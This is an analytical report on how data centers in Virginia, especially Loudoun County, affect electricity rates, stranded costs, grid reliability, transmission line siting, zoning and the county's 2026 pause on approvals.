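JLARC's finding that data centers pay their full cost was challenged within a year. In its cost study for the 2025 rate case, Dominion separated the largest steady users, mostly data centers, from the rest of GS-4. It then calculated each group's rate of return, which is Dominion's profit from the group as a percentage of its investment in serving that group.

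| Group | Return overall | Return on transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Largest steady users | 6.28% | 3.01% |
| Rest of GS-4 | 20.75% | 22.41% |

The largest users' returns were the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting. JLARC's consultant had looked at GS-4 as a whole, and a gap like this one may not show in a class average. If the largest users accounted for three-quarters of the investment in the old GS-4 class, its combined return would have been 9.9 percent, which would have attracted little attention.

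The 3.01 percent figure is weaker evidence than the overall return, because the study used the average and excess method for transmission, while Dominion's transmission rates are based on the twelve monthly peaks. The SCC therefore ordered a closer look at transmission in 2026 and told Dominion to develop alternatives to that method for its next full rate case, in 2027.

Many residents told the SCC that Dominion wanted higher rates mainly to subsidize data centers. The commission answered that inflation had also raised the company's costs. It allowed an increase of $11.24 a month for a typical household in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027, less than the $14.73 and $4.84 Dominion had requested. The approved increases cover all of Dominion's base costs, so they do not measure the effect of data centers.

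At a July 2026 hearing in the transmission case, Andrew Major, an attorney for the SCC, argued that a "glaring cross-class subsidization" in favor of new large customers would remain under any of the allocation methods (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*). The commissioners acted on this concern on 31 July, ruling that such customers must help pay for the substations and transmission lines built for them (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*). The ruling is expected to shift hundreds of millions of dollars in costs away from the public (Aton, 2026, *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*).

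The ruling leaves out the larger lines farther up the grid, which many customers share. The SCC told Dominion to return in the fall with further proposals (Kiser (2026), *Virginia Commission Orders Dominion to Develop Data Center Cost Plan*). The energy company NextEra wants to buy Dominion, but the chance to address data center costs in the merger case has probably passed. When the SCC's hearings opened in November, the two companies' attorney, Joe Reid, said the case was not the place to argue over whether data centers pay their fair share (DiGangi (2026), *NextEra-Dominion merger hearings kick off with focus on scope*).

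### Stranded cost

Utilities recover the cost of plants and lines over 20 to 40 years, and a data center may not stay that long. Suppose Dominion spends $200 million on lines for one campus and recovers the cost evenly over 40 years. If the campus closes after five years, $175 million is still unrecovered. Unless another customer needs the lines, that becomes a stranded cost, which everyone else on the system has to pay. Stranded costs can also arise when utilities build for data centers that never open.

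A few companies account for most of the industry in Virginia, so JLARC warns that demand could fall substantially if one company dropped a line of AI products. In December 2024 it said this had not yet happened. Dominion tries to limit the risk by building for the load it expects to meter. If data centers in an area request 2,000 MW but Dominion expects them to use 1,000 MW, it builds transmission for 1,000 MW. The SCC was also cautious in the 2025 rate case, when it let Dominion include in rates only the forecast data center spending on projects backed by signed agreements or construction letters.

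Data centers pose a greater financial risk to cooperatives. JLARC expects most future data center growth to occur in cooperatives' territories. By 2030, data centers could account for 80 percent or more of sales at three Virginia cooperatives, even if growth is half what it would be without constraints. If one large customer failed to pay for its power, a cooperative's other members would have to cover the bill, and a large enough bill could bankrupt the cooperative. To reduce this risk, cooperatives buy power for data centers separately from power for their other members.

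JLARC's *Recommendations for Legislative Action* (2024) recommends that the General Assembly require Dominion to file a plan for stranded costs. The SCC dealt with much of the problem first, by creating a new rate class.

### Dominion's rate class for very large customers

The new class, GS-5, begins on 1 January 2027. It covers customers that need at least 25 MW at one site and have a load factor of at least 75 percent, meaning their average use is at least three-quarters of their peak. Few customers other than data centers use power so steadily.

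| Term | What the SCC approved | Effect on a 100 MW data center |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 14 years, of which up to four can be a gradual start | As few as ten years at full size |
| Minimum transmission and distribution charges | 85 percent of contracted demand | Pays for at least 85 MW |
| Minimum generation charge | 60 percent of contracted demand | Pays for at least 60 MW |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, cut by up to 70 percent for good credit | $45 million to $150 million at the start |
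| Exit fee | The minimum charges for the rest of the contract | Owed if it closes early |

Dominion releases one-fourteenth of the collateral each year. Customers must also give three years' notice before reducing their demand, according to *The SCC Decides*, an account by the Thomas Jefferson Institute, a Virginia policy group. A data center that used only 40 MW of its contracted 100 MW would still pay for 60 MW of generation and 85 MW of transmission.

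The minimum charges protect other customers well during the 14-year contract, but the equipment lasts longer. If Dominion paid off a line evenly over 40 years, 65 percent of its cost would still be unpaid when the contract ended. The Piedmont Environmental Council had asked for 20-year contracts, which would reduce that to 50 percent. The minimum generation charge also excludes PJM capacity costs, which have risen faster than almost anything else on the bill.

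Under Dominion's new GS-5 rules, the minimum charges do not apply to anyone the utility served before 2016, and the 14-year contract and collateral requirements apply only to customers who sign up and start service from 2027 onward. Developers therefore had a reason to sign before the end of 2026. GS-5 does not help cooperative members, since it covers only Dominion's own customers.

GS-5 has not started, so there is no evidence yet that it works. The 2027 rate case should show whether the return from the largest users has risen from 6.28 percent, but that would measure how costs are divided, not how well GS-5 protects against stranded costs. The exit fee would be tested only if a large data center closed early or never reached its contracted size. The SCC has ordered Dominion to report every exit fee it collects.

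The commission approved the GS-5 rate class in November 2025 but had to order separate contributions toward transmission eight months later. A new class lets regulators see the cost of serving data centers and set their rates accordingly, but regulators still have to decide what share of grid costs to charge them.

### When data centers drop off the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 60 data centers in Northern Virginia stopped drawing power from the grid within a minute and a half. Together they had been using about 1,500 MW, as much as a large gas plant produces. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a review of the event in January 2025.

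A lightning arrester had failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches tried several times to put the line back in service, and each attempt caused a brief dip in voltage across the area. The data centers' own protective systems responded to the dips by switching the servers to batteries and diesel generators; the utility did not disconnect any of the data centers. After three dips in a minute, some of those systems keep the servers on backup power until a technician resets them.

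Losing demand so suddenly is dangerous because power plants keep producing as much as before, which pushes up the grid's frequency and voltage. Operators brought both back to normal, and there were no blackouts. A larger loss could also trip power plants, so the risk grows with the size of the cluster. NERC set up a task force on large loads and in 2025 issued an alert that recommended changes to how utilities study and connect them. Data centers can reduce the danger by setting their equipment to stay connected during short voltage dips and to return to the grid gradually.

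A power shortage is a separate risk. PJM aims for a reserve of 20 percent above peak demand, enough to keep shortages to about one day in ten years. Its latest auction secured 14.4 percent, 6,831 MW short of the requirement. PJM says it may still serve everyone, but with less margin for failures. Utility Dive reports that in July 2026 PJM's board was preparing both an emergency auction for more capacity and a plan called "connect and manage". The plan would let new data centers connect before there was enough capacity for them, but they might have to cut their use when power ran short.

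Utilities can also make new customers wait. Dominion stopped connecting data centers in Loudoun for three months in 2022 because its lines could not carry the load, and in July 2024 it told large customers across its territory to expect delays of another one to three years. JLARC found no legal objection to delays caused by a lack of transmission capacity. It was unsure whether a utility could refuse to connect a customer because there were too few power plants, and asked the legislature to settle the question.

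Data centers could ease strain on the grid by drawing less power from it in emergencies. E3 calculated that if Virginia's data centers offset 10 percent of their load at those times, with batteries or cleaner backup generators, the grid would gain the equivalent of 2,000 to 2,400 MW. None of the companies took part in such programs when JLARC studied them, and they said their customers' computing could not be delayed.

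### One county's taxes and a region's bills

PJM's auction secures power for more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia (PJM, 2026). If all of the $6.3 billion that the market monitor attributes to data centers reached customers, it would average about $94 per person for the year. That figure covers data centers throughout PJM, not just Loudoun's, and businesses would pay part of it directly. Loudoun expects to collect nearly $3,000 per resident in data center taxes in fiscal 2027, while households as far away as New Jersey can end up paying toward the capacity its data centers need.

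State regulators can correct only some of this. The SCC can move costs from Virginia households to Virginia data centers, but it cannot change how PJM's auction prices affect New Jersey, because federal regulators oversee PJM's rules.

Data centers elsewhere in the region also raise Loudoun residents' power bills. JLARC expects that if growth slowed in Virginia, some of it would move to other parts of the PJM grid, such as Chicago and Ohio, where markets are already growing, and energy prices would still rise across the region. Loudoun's pause could therefore cost the county future tax revenue without doing much to lower its residents' power bills.

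## What power-line cases show about local control

Loudoun County has no vote on the routes of the high-voltage lines that supply its data centers. Since 2022, Dominion has applied to the State Corporation Commission (SCC) to build a 500-kilovolt loop around the Ashburn cluster in three parts, each named after the substations at its ends. The SCC approved Mars to Wishing Star in 2023, Aspen to Golden in 2025 and Golden to Mars in June 2026. The county contested the last two, mainly because it wanted Dominion to bury part of the line.

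| Stage | Who decides | What the county can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that the grid needs a line | PJM | No vote |
| Route and burial | SCC | Testify, then appeal |
| Private land along the route | The utility and the owner, or a court | Nothing |
| Public land along the route | The public body that owns it | Refuse the use of its own land |
| Substations at each end | County board | Refuse |

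### From a forecast to a finding of need

PJM, the regional grid organization, starts with a forecast of peak demand. In its 2025 forecast, demand in Dominion's zone grows by about 6 percent a year for ten years, according to the Golden-to-Mars application, which Dominion filed under its legal name, Virginia Electric and Power Company (2025). That adds up to about 80 percent. Planners put the forecast into a computer model of the grid, switch off one line at a time and check whether the others could carry the power.

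Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, share a load of 1,600 MW. On a normal day each carries 800 MW. If one fails, the other has to carry all 1,600 MW and overheats, so the grid fails the test. A third line would solve the problem, but it would be unnecessary if the forecast load were 1,000 MW.

Utilities have to fix any failure the model predicts, because the reliability standards are mandatory and fines can reach $1.3 million a day for each violation. PJM's model showed overloads in eastern Loudoun by the summer of 2028. PJM invited proposals in the spring of 2023, received three and recommended Dominion's, which its board approved that December. Dominion applied to the SCC 15 months later. The SCC could still have found the line unnecessary, but most of the argument in Virginia was about the line's route and whether to bury it.

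### What a county can do at the SCC

The Aspen-to-Golden case went to the Supreme Court of Virginia, whose opinion, *Lansdowne Conservancy v. State Corporation Commission* (Chafin, 2026), sets out the rules. The SCC can approve a line of 138 kilovolts or more only if it finds that the line is needed and that the route keeps harm to scenery, historic and cultural sites and the environment as low as reasonably practicable. The commissioners weigh that harm against cost, engineering and timing.

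A hearing examiner, who acts much like a trial judge, took public comments by phone and in Loudoun, then heard witnesses over about a week in September 2024. The public overwhelmingly wanted Dominion to bury at least part of the line. The examiner recommended building it overhead in a 175-page report, and the commission agreed.

A county can call witnesses, question the utility's witnesses and appeal. It can also require the SCC to consider the county's land-use plan and the costs and benefits of burying the line. Loudoun did both, since its plan discourages new overhead lines along major roads. But the court held that "considering" a plan only means thinking about it with some care. By law, the SCC's approval of a line also counts as compliance with local plans and zoning, so the county had no separate approval to withhold.

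One practical reason to deny counties a veto is that a single power line may need approval from many of them. If a line crossed ten counties and each independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, there would be only about a 35 percent chance that all ten would agree.

The zoning exemption covers power lines but not substations, and a line needs a substation at each end. Loudoun's board therefore had some leverage over the Golden-to-Mars line until it approved the Golden Substation on 5 November 2026. In return, the board got earlier grid power for the Vantage campus in Sterling but no change to the line, which All Virginia News notes is outside its authority.

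### Taking the land

A utility with the SCC's approval can take private land it needs for the line, but it has to pay for it. Dominion usually tries first to buy an easement, a permanent right to use a strip of land. The owner keeps the strip but can't build or grow tall trees on it. Most of the Golden-to-Mars strip is 100 to 150 feet wide, or 12 to 18 acres per mile.

If the owner and the utility can't agree on a price, a court sets one that covers the value of the strip and any loss in value to the rest of the property. Suppose two neighboring homes are worth $900,000 each. The line takes a strip worth $60,000 from one lot, and the sight of it lowers the value of the rest of that property and of the neighbor's home by 10 percent. The first owner receives $60,000 for the strip and $84,000 for the loss in value to the rest. The neighbor, whose home loses $90,000 in value, usually receives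 nothing.

Local government could withhold consent for power lines across its own property, a power it otherwise lacked. Dominion told the SCC that it could not build four of its five proposed routes without the consent of the county supervisors or the school board, a separate elected body, because those routes cross their land or easements.

### Golden-to-Mars

The hardest stretch of the line runs past Loudoun Valley Estates, a group of neighborhoods in Ashburn, near Rock Ridge High School and Rosa Lee Carter Elementary. On 25 March 2025 the school board voted 8 to 1 against any overhead route across its property. Three days later Dominion applied for Route 3, which it believed would affect school land least. The company warned that if the school board kept refusing, it would switch to Route 5, the most damaging of the five routes but the only one it could then build.

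Hundreds of residents came to the hearings, and most who testified opposed an overhead line. They feared for their views, their home values and their children's health, although Dominion denied in its application that the fields around power lines cause harm. On 9 April 2026 the SCC approved an overhead line and chose Route 4, which mostly follows the Broad Run floodplain. The route has no homes within 100 feet of its center line and fewer homes within 250 to 500 feet than the other routes (States Newsroom, *SCC approves Loudoun transmission line, nixes undergrounding; final route to be determined*, 2026). The local congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, objected that it still ran "very close to homes and schools" (*Rep. Subramanyam Statement on SCC Decision to Allow Aboveground Transmission Lines*, 2026).

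Route 4 crosses school land, so the SCC needed the school board's consent. If the board refused, the commissioners would approve Route 3A, which they considered inferior "by almost every objective measure", according to Blue Ridge Leader's *SCC Approves Route 3A for Golden-Mars Transmission Line Project*. On 24 June the school board and the county asked for a delay until mid-August, but the county withdrew from the request the next day. The SCC refused the delay and, on 29 June, approved Route 3A.

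Vicky Hu has lived beside the route of Dominion's planned Loudoun transmission line for more than 20 years. *Subramanyam questions Loudoun transmission line route process* (Heckt, 2026) reports that Dominion plans to put a 165-foot steel pole in the middle of her backyard and cut down the trees around it. The school board's refusal kept the line off school property but moved it closer to homes. The board may have hoped that holding out would force Dominion to bury the line. It also had a political reason to refuse. George Mason University professor David Ramadan told Pope (2026), in *Potential powerline puts local officials in a bind*, that any official who votes to approve a power line through the community will be in trouble with constituents.

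Local officials and a homeowners association appealed to the Supreme Court of Virginia in late October, according to *Battle over Loudoun County power lines heads to Virginia Supreme Court* (Ramirez, 2026). Hu has filed a separate appeal. The appeals look unlikely to succeed on whether the lines are needed or should be buried. The court ruled against Loudoun on both points in February, and it overturns the SCC's findings of fact only if the evidence does not support them.

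Congressman Subramanyam has asked the SCC to look at three more routes, along Route 606 or on federal land west of Dulles Airport's runways. He had heard that federal agencies would probably refuse, but he says the head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which owns some of the land, raised no technical objection in July.

### Why the SCC refused burial

| | Aspen to Golden | Golden to Mars |
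|---|---|---|
| Cost overhead | $689 million | $513 million |
| Cost with part of the line buried | $1.11 billion | Up to $1.5 billion |
| SCC approved the overhead line | February 2025 | April 2026 |

In both cases, the county's side estimated the cost of burial. The Aspen-to-Golden plan would have buried three of the line's nine miles for an extra $423 million, or $141 million a mile. Other witnesses thought burial could cost far more.

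Loudoun could probably afford that. Borrowing $423 million over 30 years at 4 percent would cost the county about $24 million a year, less than 2 percent of its data center tax revenue. Borrowing an extra $1 billion for Golden-to-Mars on the same terms would take 4 to 5 percent of that revenue. In 2026 the legislature passed bills to let the SCC choose four lines for burial and share the extra cost with localities. The commissioners declined to apply them to Golden-to-Mars because they were not persuaded that burial was technically feasible.

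The engineering objections to burying the lines are harder to answer. Utilities rarely bury 500-kilovolt lines, and the examiner in the Aspen-to-Golden case found that nobody in the United States had buried one on that scale. Crews would have to dig through shallow diabase, a hard igneous rock, and move existing pipes and cables. A buried line also needs a yard at each end where it goes underground, and the SCC found no site for one on Golden-to-Mars.

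The county's plan to bury the Aspen-to-Golden line had gaps. Its route was unclear and seemed to pass under planned homes and the property and cemetery of a historic church. The county and a local property owners' group argued that the SCC was demanding a finished application from people who were only proposing an alternative. The court answered that filling the gaps would take time and that little was left. A county that wants a line buried therefore needs a nearly complete design, and utilities have far more engineers to produce one.

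The 2028 deadline was a major factor in both cases, because burial would take years longer. But the overhead line may be late too. Dominion told the SCC that it would need about 30 months after a final order to finish Golden-to-Mars. Thirty months from 29 June 2026 is the end of December 2028, half a year after PJM expects the overloads to begin. Dominion may be able to finish sooner. If it can't, the SCC will have accepted some delay for an overhead line but rejected burial because its delay would be longer.

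### Valley North

Loudoun's next dispute is in the west of the county, away from the main data center cluster. The Valley Link Transmission Company has proposed Valley North, a 765-kilovolt line with a higher voltage than the Ashburn loop. The company says the line would make the region's power supply more reliable. On 15 September 2026 the Board of Supervisors passed a resolution opposing the project in its current form. Chair Phyllis Randall and Supervisor Caleb Kershner introduced the resolution jointly.

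The resolution doesn't bind anyone. Valley Link has told the county that it won't yet commit to burying the line, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun Officials Meet on Proposed Transmission Line Route* (2026). In early November the company was still holding open houses for residents, and the project needed the SCC's approval. Loudoun's best chance to influence the route is probably now, before the company settles on one and defends it at a hearing. The county should also find out early which public land the possible routes cross.

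### Lines through places without data centers

The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project would run through Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties, mostly across farmland. PJM says the region's grid needs it. Opponents see it mainly as a way to carry power to Northern Virginia's data centers.

The fight so far has been over whether surveyors can enter private land. A transmission company has to study soils, streams and property lines before it can finish a design, so owners who keep its crews out can slow the project down. Owners in the three counties refused, including one who had bought back a family farm to preserve it, and the company went to court. The latest ruling lets it survey private land even though Maryland's regulators have not approved the line, according to Focal News' *Maryland Landowners Ask Supreme Court to Block Power Line Surveys* (2026).

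In early November, opponents asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case (Willis, 2026, *Opponents of controversial Maryland power line ask Supreme Court*). The court accepts very few such requests, so the ruling will probably stand. It covers surveys, though, and does not give the company the right to build.

State regulators, unlike counties, can still reject a power line. In West Virginia, NextEra wants to build the MidAtlantic Resiliency Link, a 500-kilovolt line that PJM selected in 2023. In September, state regulators refused to delay their review of the project, whose need and route were already in question (Walton, *West Virginia regulators reject delay in review of NextEra's MARL project*, 2026). At hearings in October, two of the three commissioners questioned whether the line was necessary (News and Sentinel, *PSC questions local property and rate impacts of grid expansion*,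 2026). If those two vote against the line, it will lack state approval, which a PJM finding can't replace.

### Who benefits from a line and who lives with it

The case for overriding local objections is that the grid is shared. The part of Loudoun that Golden-to-Mars would serve includes Dulles Airport and tens of thousands of homes as well as data centers, and an overload there could cause outages well beyond the county. A Maryland county that refused to host a line would also still depend on plants and lines elsewhere, as every place on the grid does.

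People along the route answer that they would not need the line without the data centers. Hu lives in the county that collects the tax revenue and at least benefits from its lower tax rate, while a farmer in Carroll County gets no share of that revenue. Utilities pay modest local property taxes on their lines. At Loudoun's rate of $0.805 per $100, a utility would owe about $4 million a year on a line assessed at $500 million, less than the tax on one typical data center building.

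Maryland customers may also have to pay for such lines. The state's ratepayer advocate has complained to federal regulators that PJM charges households for data center lines that don't benefit them, and state lawmakers back the complaint (Howland, 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). Virginia has begun to make data centers pay for new high-voltage lines (Williams, 2026, *Virginia Data Centers Must Pay for New Transmission Infrastructure*), but it has no power over what Maryland customers are charged.

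I think the objection about fairness is stronger than the objection about need.

The hearings can include modeling to test whether a power line is needed, but the process has no step for judging whether the places that host the line get a fair return.

### What the case record proves

A completed case is good evidence that the grid would overload if demand grew as forecast. In the Aspen-to-Golden case, PJM's model showed that 21 lines and other pieces of equipment would exceed their limits without the project. The SCC's staff checked the model and confirmed both the overloads and that the new line would remove them. Neither the county nor the property owners' group challenged that check when they cross-examined the staff's witness.

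The record also includes careful comparisons of routes by length, nearby homes and land crossed. Its cost figures are less firm. In March 2025, Dominion estimated that Golden-to-Mars would cost $402 million in 2024 dollars. By the April 2026 order, the estimate had reached $513 million.

The staff's check tests whether the forecast demand would overload a line, not whether that demand will arrive. PJM's forecast has some outside support, since the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center made one for JLARC that closely matched it. Recorded summer peak demand in Dominion's zone also grew 5 percent, from 21,993 MW in 2023 to 23,127 MW in 2024, a little below the 6.3 percent a year that PJM now forecasts for summer. One year's peak depends heavily on the weather, so this is only a rough comparison.

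Loudoun's pause on approvals could change the forecast more than any hearing has. It will probably make little difference by 2028, because developers already have approval for many of the buildings due by then, but it could have a larger effect on later growth. As part of the Golden-to-Mars project, Dominion plans a 1.9-mile line on which it expects to add at least two more substations for future data centers. The county has suspended approvals for both the substations and the data centers they would serve.

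## What zoning votes and lawsuits show about land use

Loudoun's supervisors suspended approvals of data centers and substations while data centers were supplying 45 percent of the county's tax revenue. A vote like that is better evidence of what officials think than a speech, because refusing one typical building costs the county about $7.2 million a year. Such a vote also comes late, because earlier boards settled where most of today's data centers would stand when they drew the zoning map, often before anyone expected a data center there.

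### How data centers came to stand beside homes

Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) found that 29 percent of data center properties in eight localities were within 200 feet of land zoned for homes, while over 60 percent were more than 500 feet away. Those localities have 93 percent of the state's data centers. JLARC measured from property line to property line, so the buildings themselves are farther from the houses. The figures indicate how many data centers have residential neighbors but are a poor guide to what those neighbors see or hear.

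Old zoning rules explain much of why data centers are so close to homes. Ten years before JLARC's study, data centers were far smaller and looked like office buildings, and localities wrote their rules for such buildings. Loudoun classed data centers as offices. Neighboring Fairfax County classed them as telecommunications facilities until 2021, which let developers build them on land zoned for homes.

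Some zoning maps also put industry beside houses, with no shops or offices in between. The Great Oak subdivision in Prince William and the Bren Mar neighborhood in Fairfax both border industrial land. One site next to Bren Mar adjoins two townhouse complexes, but the rules required a setback of only 40 feet from the property line. The developer plans to leave more room. In other places, boards allowed homes in areas that were mostly industrial.

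Data center companies often bought land years before they used it. By 2022, according to D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*, they had begun to build on office and research sites near Loudoun neighborhoods, and residents who had largely accepted the industry began to object. The county board had no vote on buildings that zoning allowed by right. Opposition grew in 2023, when Dominion announced four new overhead power lines.

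Supervisors approved some of the most disputed projects. Prince William's board rezoned land for Devlin Technology Park, which adjoins a school and is about 80 feet from land zoned for homes. Loudoun's board approved the True North project in an area where the county's long-term plan did not support data centers, and let another company exceed the height and floor area limits near homes. County staff had recommended against both Loudoun decisions.

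JLARC nevertheless saw no compelling reason for the state to take over siting decisions, because only a minority of data centers had harmed residents and the main host counties were tightening their rules. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but leaving the decisions to local boards means that neighbors of a badly placed site must rely on the same boards that granted the exceptions.

### What setbacks cost and what else the land could hold

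A setback protects neighbors but can add millions of dollars to the cost of a site. A one-story data center of 250,000 square feet, 500 feet on each side, needs 7.7 acres if it has 40 feet of open ground all around it. Widening the gap to 200 feet on the one side that faces homes adds 2.1 acres, and widening it on all four sides adds 10.9. At $3 million an acre, the high end of recent prices in Northern Virginia, the extra land would cost $6.4 million or $33 million. A developer can avoid buying it by building taller, but that makes the building more visible to the neighbors.

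Since December 2023, Loudoun has required data centers next to residential areas to be at least 200 feet from the property line, though older zoning rules still govern parts of the county. In 2024, Fairfax began requiring data centers to be at least 200 feet from residential property, and their outdoor equipment at least 300 feet unless a building stands in between. It also barred data centers within a mile of a Metro station. The Metro rule is probably meant to keep land near the trains for homes and for shops and offices, which need customers and workers nearby more than data centers do, rather than to limit noise.

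It is hard to measure how much housing data centers displace because nobody records the homes that builders would have put up on the land. Land prices are the best clue. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* mentions a farm in Woodbridge, in Prince William County, valued at $2 million with an initial asking price of $50 million. A buyer might pay less than that, and the agent planned to lower the price, but no home builder could pay anything close to it.

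Data centers' water use is a bigger issue in some parts of Virginia than across the state as a whole. JLARC estimated that they used 2.1 billion gallons in 2023, over a third of it reclaimed wastewater, and that they accounted for less than 0.5 percent of all water withdrawn in the state. But 11 buildings used more than 50 million gallons each, and one used 243 million, about 36 times as much as an average large office building. At the six water utilities JLARC reviewed, data centers used between 0.2 and 21 percent of the water supplied, excluding reclaimed water. A county therefore needs an estimate for each project. Local planners and attorneys gave JLARC conflicting answers about whether they could require one, and JLARC recommended that the legislature give them that power.

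### Loudoun's reversal

| Date | Decision by Loudoun's board | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2025 | End by-right approval of data centers | 7–2 |
| 15 July 2025 | Approve Cross Mill Center, a new data center | 5–4 |
| 15 July 2025 | Approve a larger Arcola Grove, with a substation | 5–4 |
| 22 July 2026 | Have staff study a pause | 6–1 |
| 15 September 2026 | Deny a substation near Dulles Airport | Disputed |
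| 20 October 2026 | Deny an expansion sought by Quantum Park LLC | 7–2 |
| 5 November 2026 | Approve Dominion's Golden Substation | 6–3 |
| 17 November 2026 | Pause approvals | 7–1, with one other member not voting for or against |

The 2025 change gave the board of supervisors a vote on each new data center, and four months later the board approved two, each by a one-vote margin. One of them, Cross Mill Center, will stand beside a park and near a soccer complex, according to Piedmont Environmental Council's *Loudoun Updates* (2025).

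The board also exempted some projects already under review, according to a law firm's post, *Loudoun County, Virginia, Eliminates By-Right Data Center Development* (Schneider and Stolley, 2025). An application that the county was reviewing on 12 February 2025 could proceed under the old rules if the data center was more than 500 feet from residential areas and the developer made no substantial changes. Closer projects had to seek a special exception.

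According to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*, 23 of the exempt projects were still unbuilt in September 2026. Supervisors Juli Briskman and Laura TeKrony wanted those projects to go through hearings and a board vote like any other. The board feared lawsuits and asked the county attorney for an opinion first. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told FOX 5 DC that the proposal was "just creating uncertainty" and could hurt the county's reputation with businesses.

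The legal risk differs among the 23 projects. In Virginia, a right to build generally vests once the government has approved a specific project and the owner, relying on that approval in good faith, has spent substantial money on it. A company with an approved site plan and foundations built would have a strong claim, while one that had only filed an application would have a weak one. A single resolution covering all 23 projects would invite a lawsuit from the company with the strongest claim.

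Briskman also proposed the pause. She told States Newsroom that residents had been "begging us to do something" and that the county had become "fiscally over reliant on data centers". She credited data center revenue with fully funding the schools and building a $16 million crisis center in two years, but argued that residents did not think the money outweighed the harm.

Loudoun County's pause on new data centers was meant to last while the county finished new standards for them. The standards cover siting, substations, on-site power, battery storage, noise, building heights and parking, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*. When the board began this work in September 2025, staff expected a final vote as early as December 2026 and warned that any delay could push it into 2027, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun BOS approves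 Phase 2 of data center plan*. The vote is now expected in spring 2027. If it is delayed again, the pause could end before the standards are ready.

Amazon gave up its plans for one of the most contested sites before the board acted. It had bought George Washington University's science and technology campus in Ashburn, where residents and elected officials fought the proposed data centers. Neighbors told FOX 5 DC in September that some people nearby were already looking to sell their homes. *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus* (Alnwick, 2026) reported the withdrawal on 21 October. A withdrawal is weaker evidence than a vote, since a company can also drop a site over power, cost or a change in its own needs.

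### How the pause deals with Virginia law

In July, County Attorney Leo Rogers advised the board against a moratorium, according to Venable. He said the state's Supreme Court had ruled against moratoria in general, but he cited Virginia Beach's delay of building permits during a water crisis as one that might be lawful. Unfinished zoning standards are a much weaker reason for a moratorium than a water crisis, which is an emergency that a locality can document and that new buildings would immediately worsen.

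The pause is only partial. When it was announced, the county counted 33 active "legislative" applications, which supervisors vote on, and said the board could still make exceptions for projects that involve grid reliability. Given Rogers's advice, the exempt projects that staff can approve without the board will probably go ahead.

Limiting the pause to legislative applications gives the county a reasonable defense. A board has wide discretion over a rezoning or special exception, and it can argue that it is only deciding when to vote. But the county said in 2024 that it must judge each application on its merits, and developers can argue that it is now refusing to do so. State law gives a board 12 months to act on a rezoning application unless the applicant agrees to wait longer. An application filed in June 2026 and held until November 2027 would have waited 17 months.

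Even so, a lawsuit against the pause itself might achieve little. Courts took more than two years to decide the main appeal in Prince William's largest data center case, and Loudoun's pause will end within a year. Most developers would save money by waiting, unless they can claim damages for the delay. The limited value of suing may also explain why pauses have spread despite doubts about their legality. Fluvanna County adopted one in September 2025, and Chesapeake voted in July 2026 to delay applications for eight months. Both were willing to take the legal risk, but that doesn't show that a court would uphold the pauses.

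Some Virginia officials want the legislature to decide whether counties can pause data center projects. In August 2026, Supervisor Kenny Boddye of Prince William asked the state for explicit authority to defer decisions on data centers and other heavy users of power and water while officials study the effects, according to *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects* (Kiser, 2026). Maryland counties can already impose such pauses without asking the state. Montgomery County's executive ordered a six-month pause on new applications, and its council then took up a bill to extend the pause to 18 months and cap the size of data centers.

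### Two lawsuits over earlier denials

Quantum Park LLC and Ox LLC are suing Loudoun County over data center and substation applications it denied before the pause. The fullest account is Voltgrid News' *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (2026), which relies on the local newspaper Loudoun Now and county announcements. *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (Key, 2026) also reports the suits.

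| | Quantum Park | Ox |
|---|---|---|
| What the board denied | A larger building area on an approved campus along Loudoun County Parkway | Apparently a substation near Old Ox Road |
| Date of denial | 20 October 2026 | 15 September 2026 |
| Main reasons | Conflict with the county's plan; a substation would add strain to the grid | Conflict with the county's plan; a direct connection would worsen grid constraints |
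| Damages sought | $184 million | $160 million |

The two claims add up to $344 million, but Supervisor Kristen Umstattd gave the total as $334 million. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, and the complaints would show which. Loudoun Now reported the September denial as a 7-to-3 vote, which cannot be right because the board has nine members. Loudoun Now also inferred the link between Ox and that denial. The county's announcement describes a substation for the Tech Park at Dulles and does not name Ox.

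Umstattd, who voted against the Quantum Park denial, told constituents that losing both cases would cost the equivalent of a 20 percent increase in real estate tax bills. That is about right for a single year, since Loudoun's $185.6 billion of taxable real estate yields about $1.5 billion at the current rate, and $334 million is 22 percent of that. If the county could borrow the $334 million over 30 years at 4 percent, the payments would be about $19 million a year, which would add roughly one cent to the tax rate of 80.5 cents. Data centers make up about a quarter of the county's taxable real estate, so their owners would pay about a quarter of the increase.

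Virginia courts presume that a county board's zoning vote is reasonable, so a company that sues to overturn a denial must bring evidence that it was not. The county still wins if it then presents enough evidence to make the question "fairly debatable", meaning that reasonable people could disagree about it, even if the judge would have voted for approval.

Loudoun's best evidence is probably its long-term plan, because boards are expected to follow such plans and judges are used to weighing them. The grid argument is less certain because Dominion, PJM and state regulators decide what the grid can carry, so a developer can argue that the supervisors judged a question outside their authority. The county can reply that it was considering the land that new lines would need. According to its announcement of the September denial, members feared that the substation would attract more heavy power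 users and require new high-voltage lines.

The board approved the Golden Substation seven weeks after refusing the Dulles one, which complicates the county's position. Supporters called Golden a reliability project for eastern Loudoun, while the Dulles substation would have served new customers. The distinction is sensible, but Golden will also help serve data centers, and the vote came with a promise of earlier power for one of them. Lawyers for Ox could use that to argue that the board's reasons changed depending on the deal it was offered.

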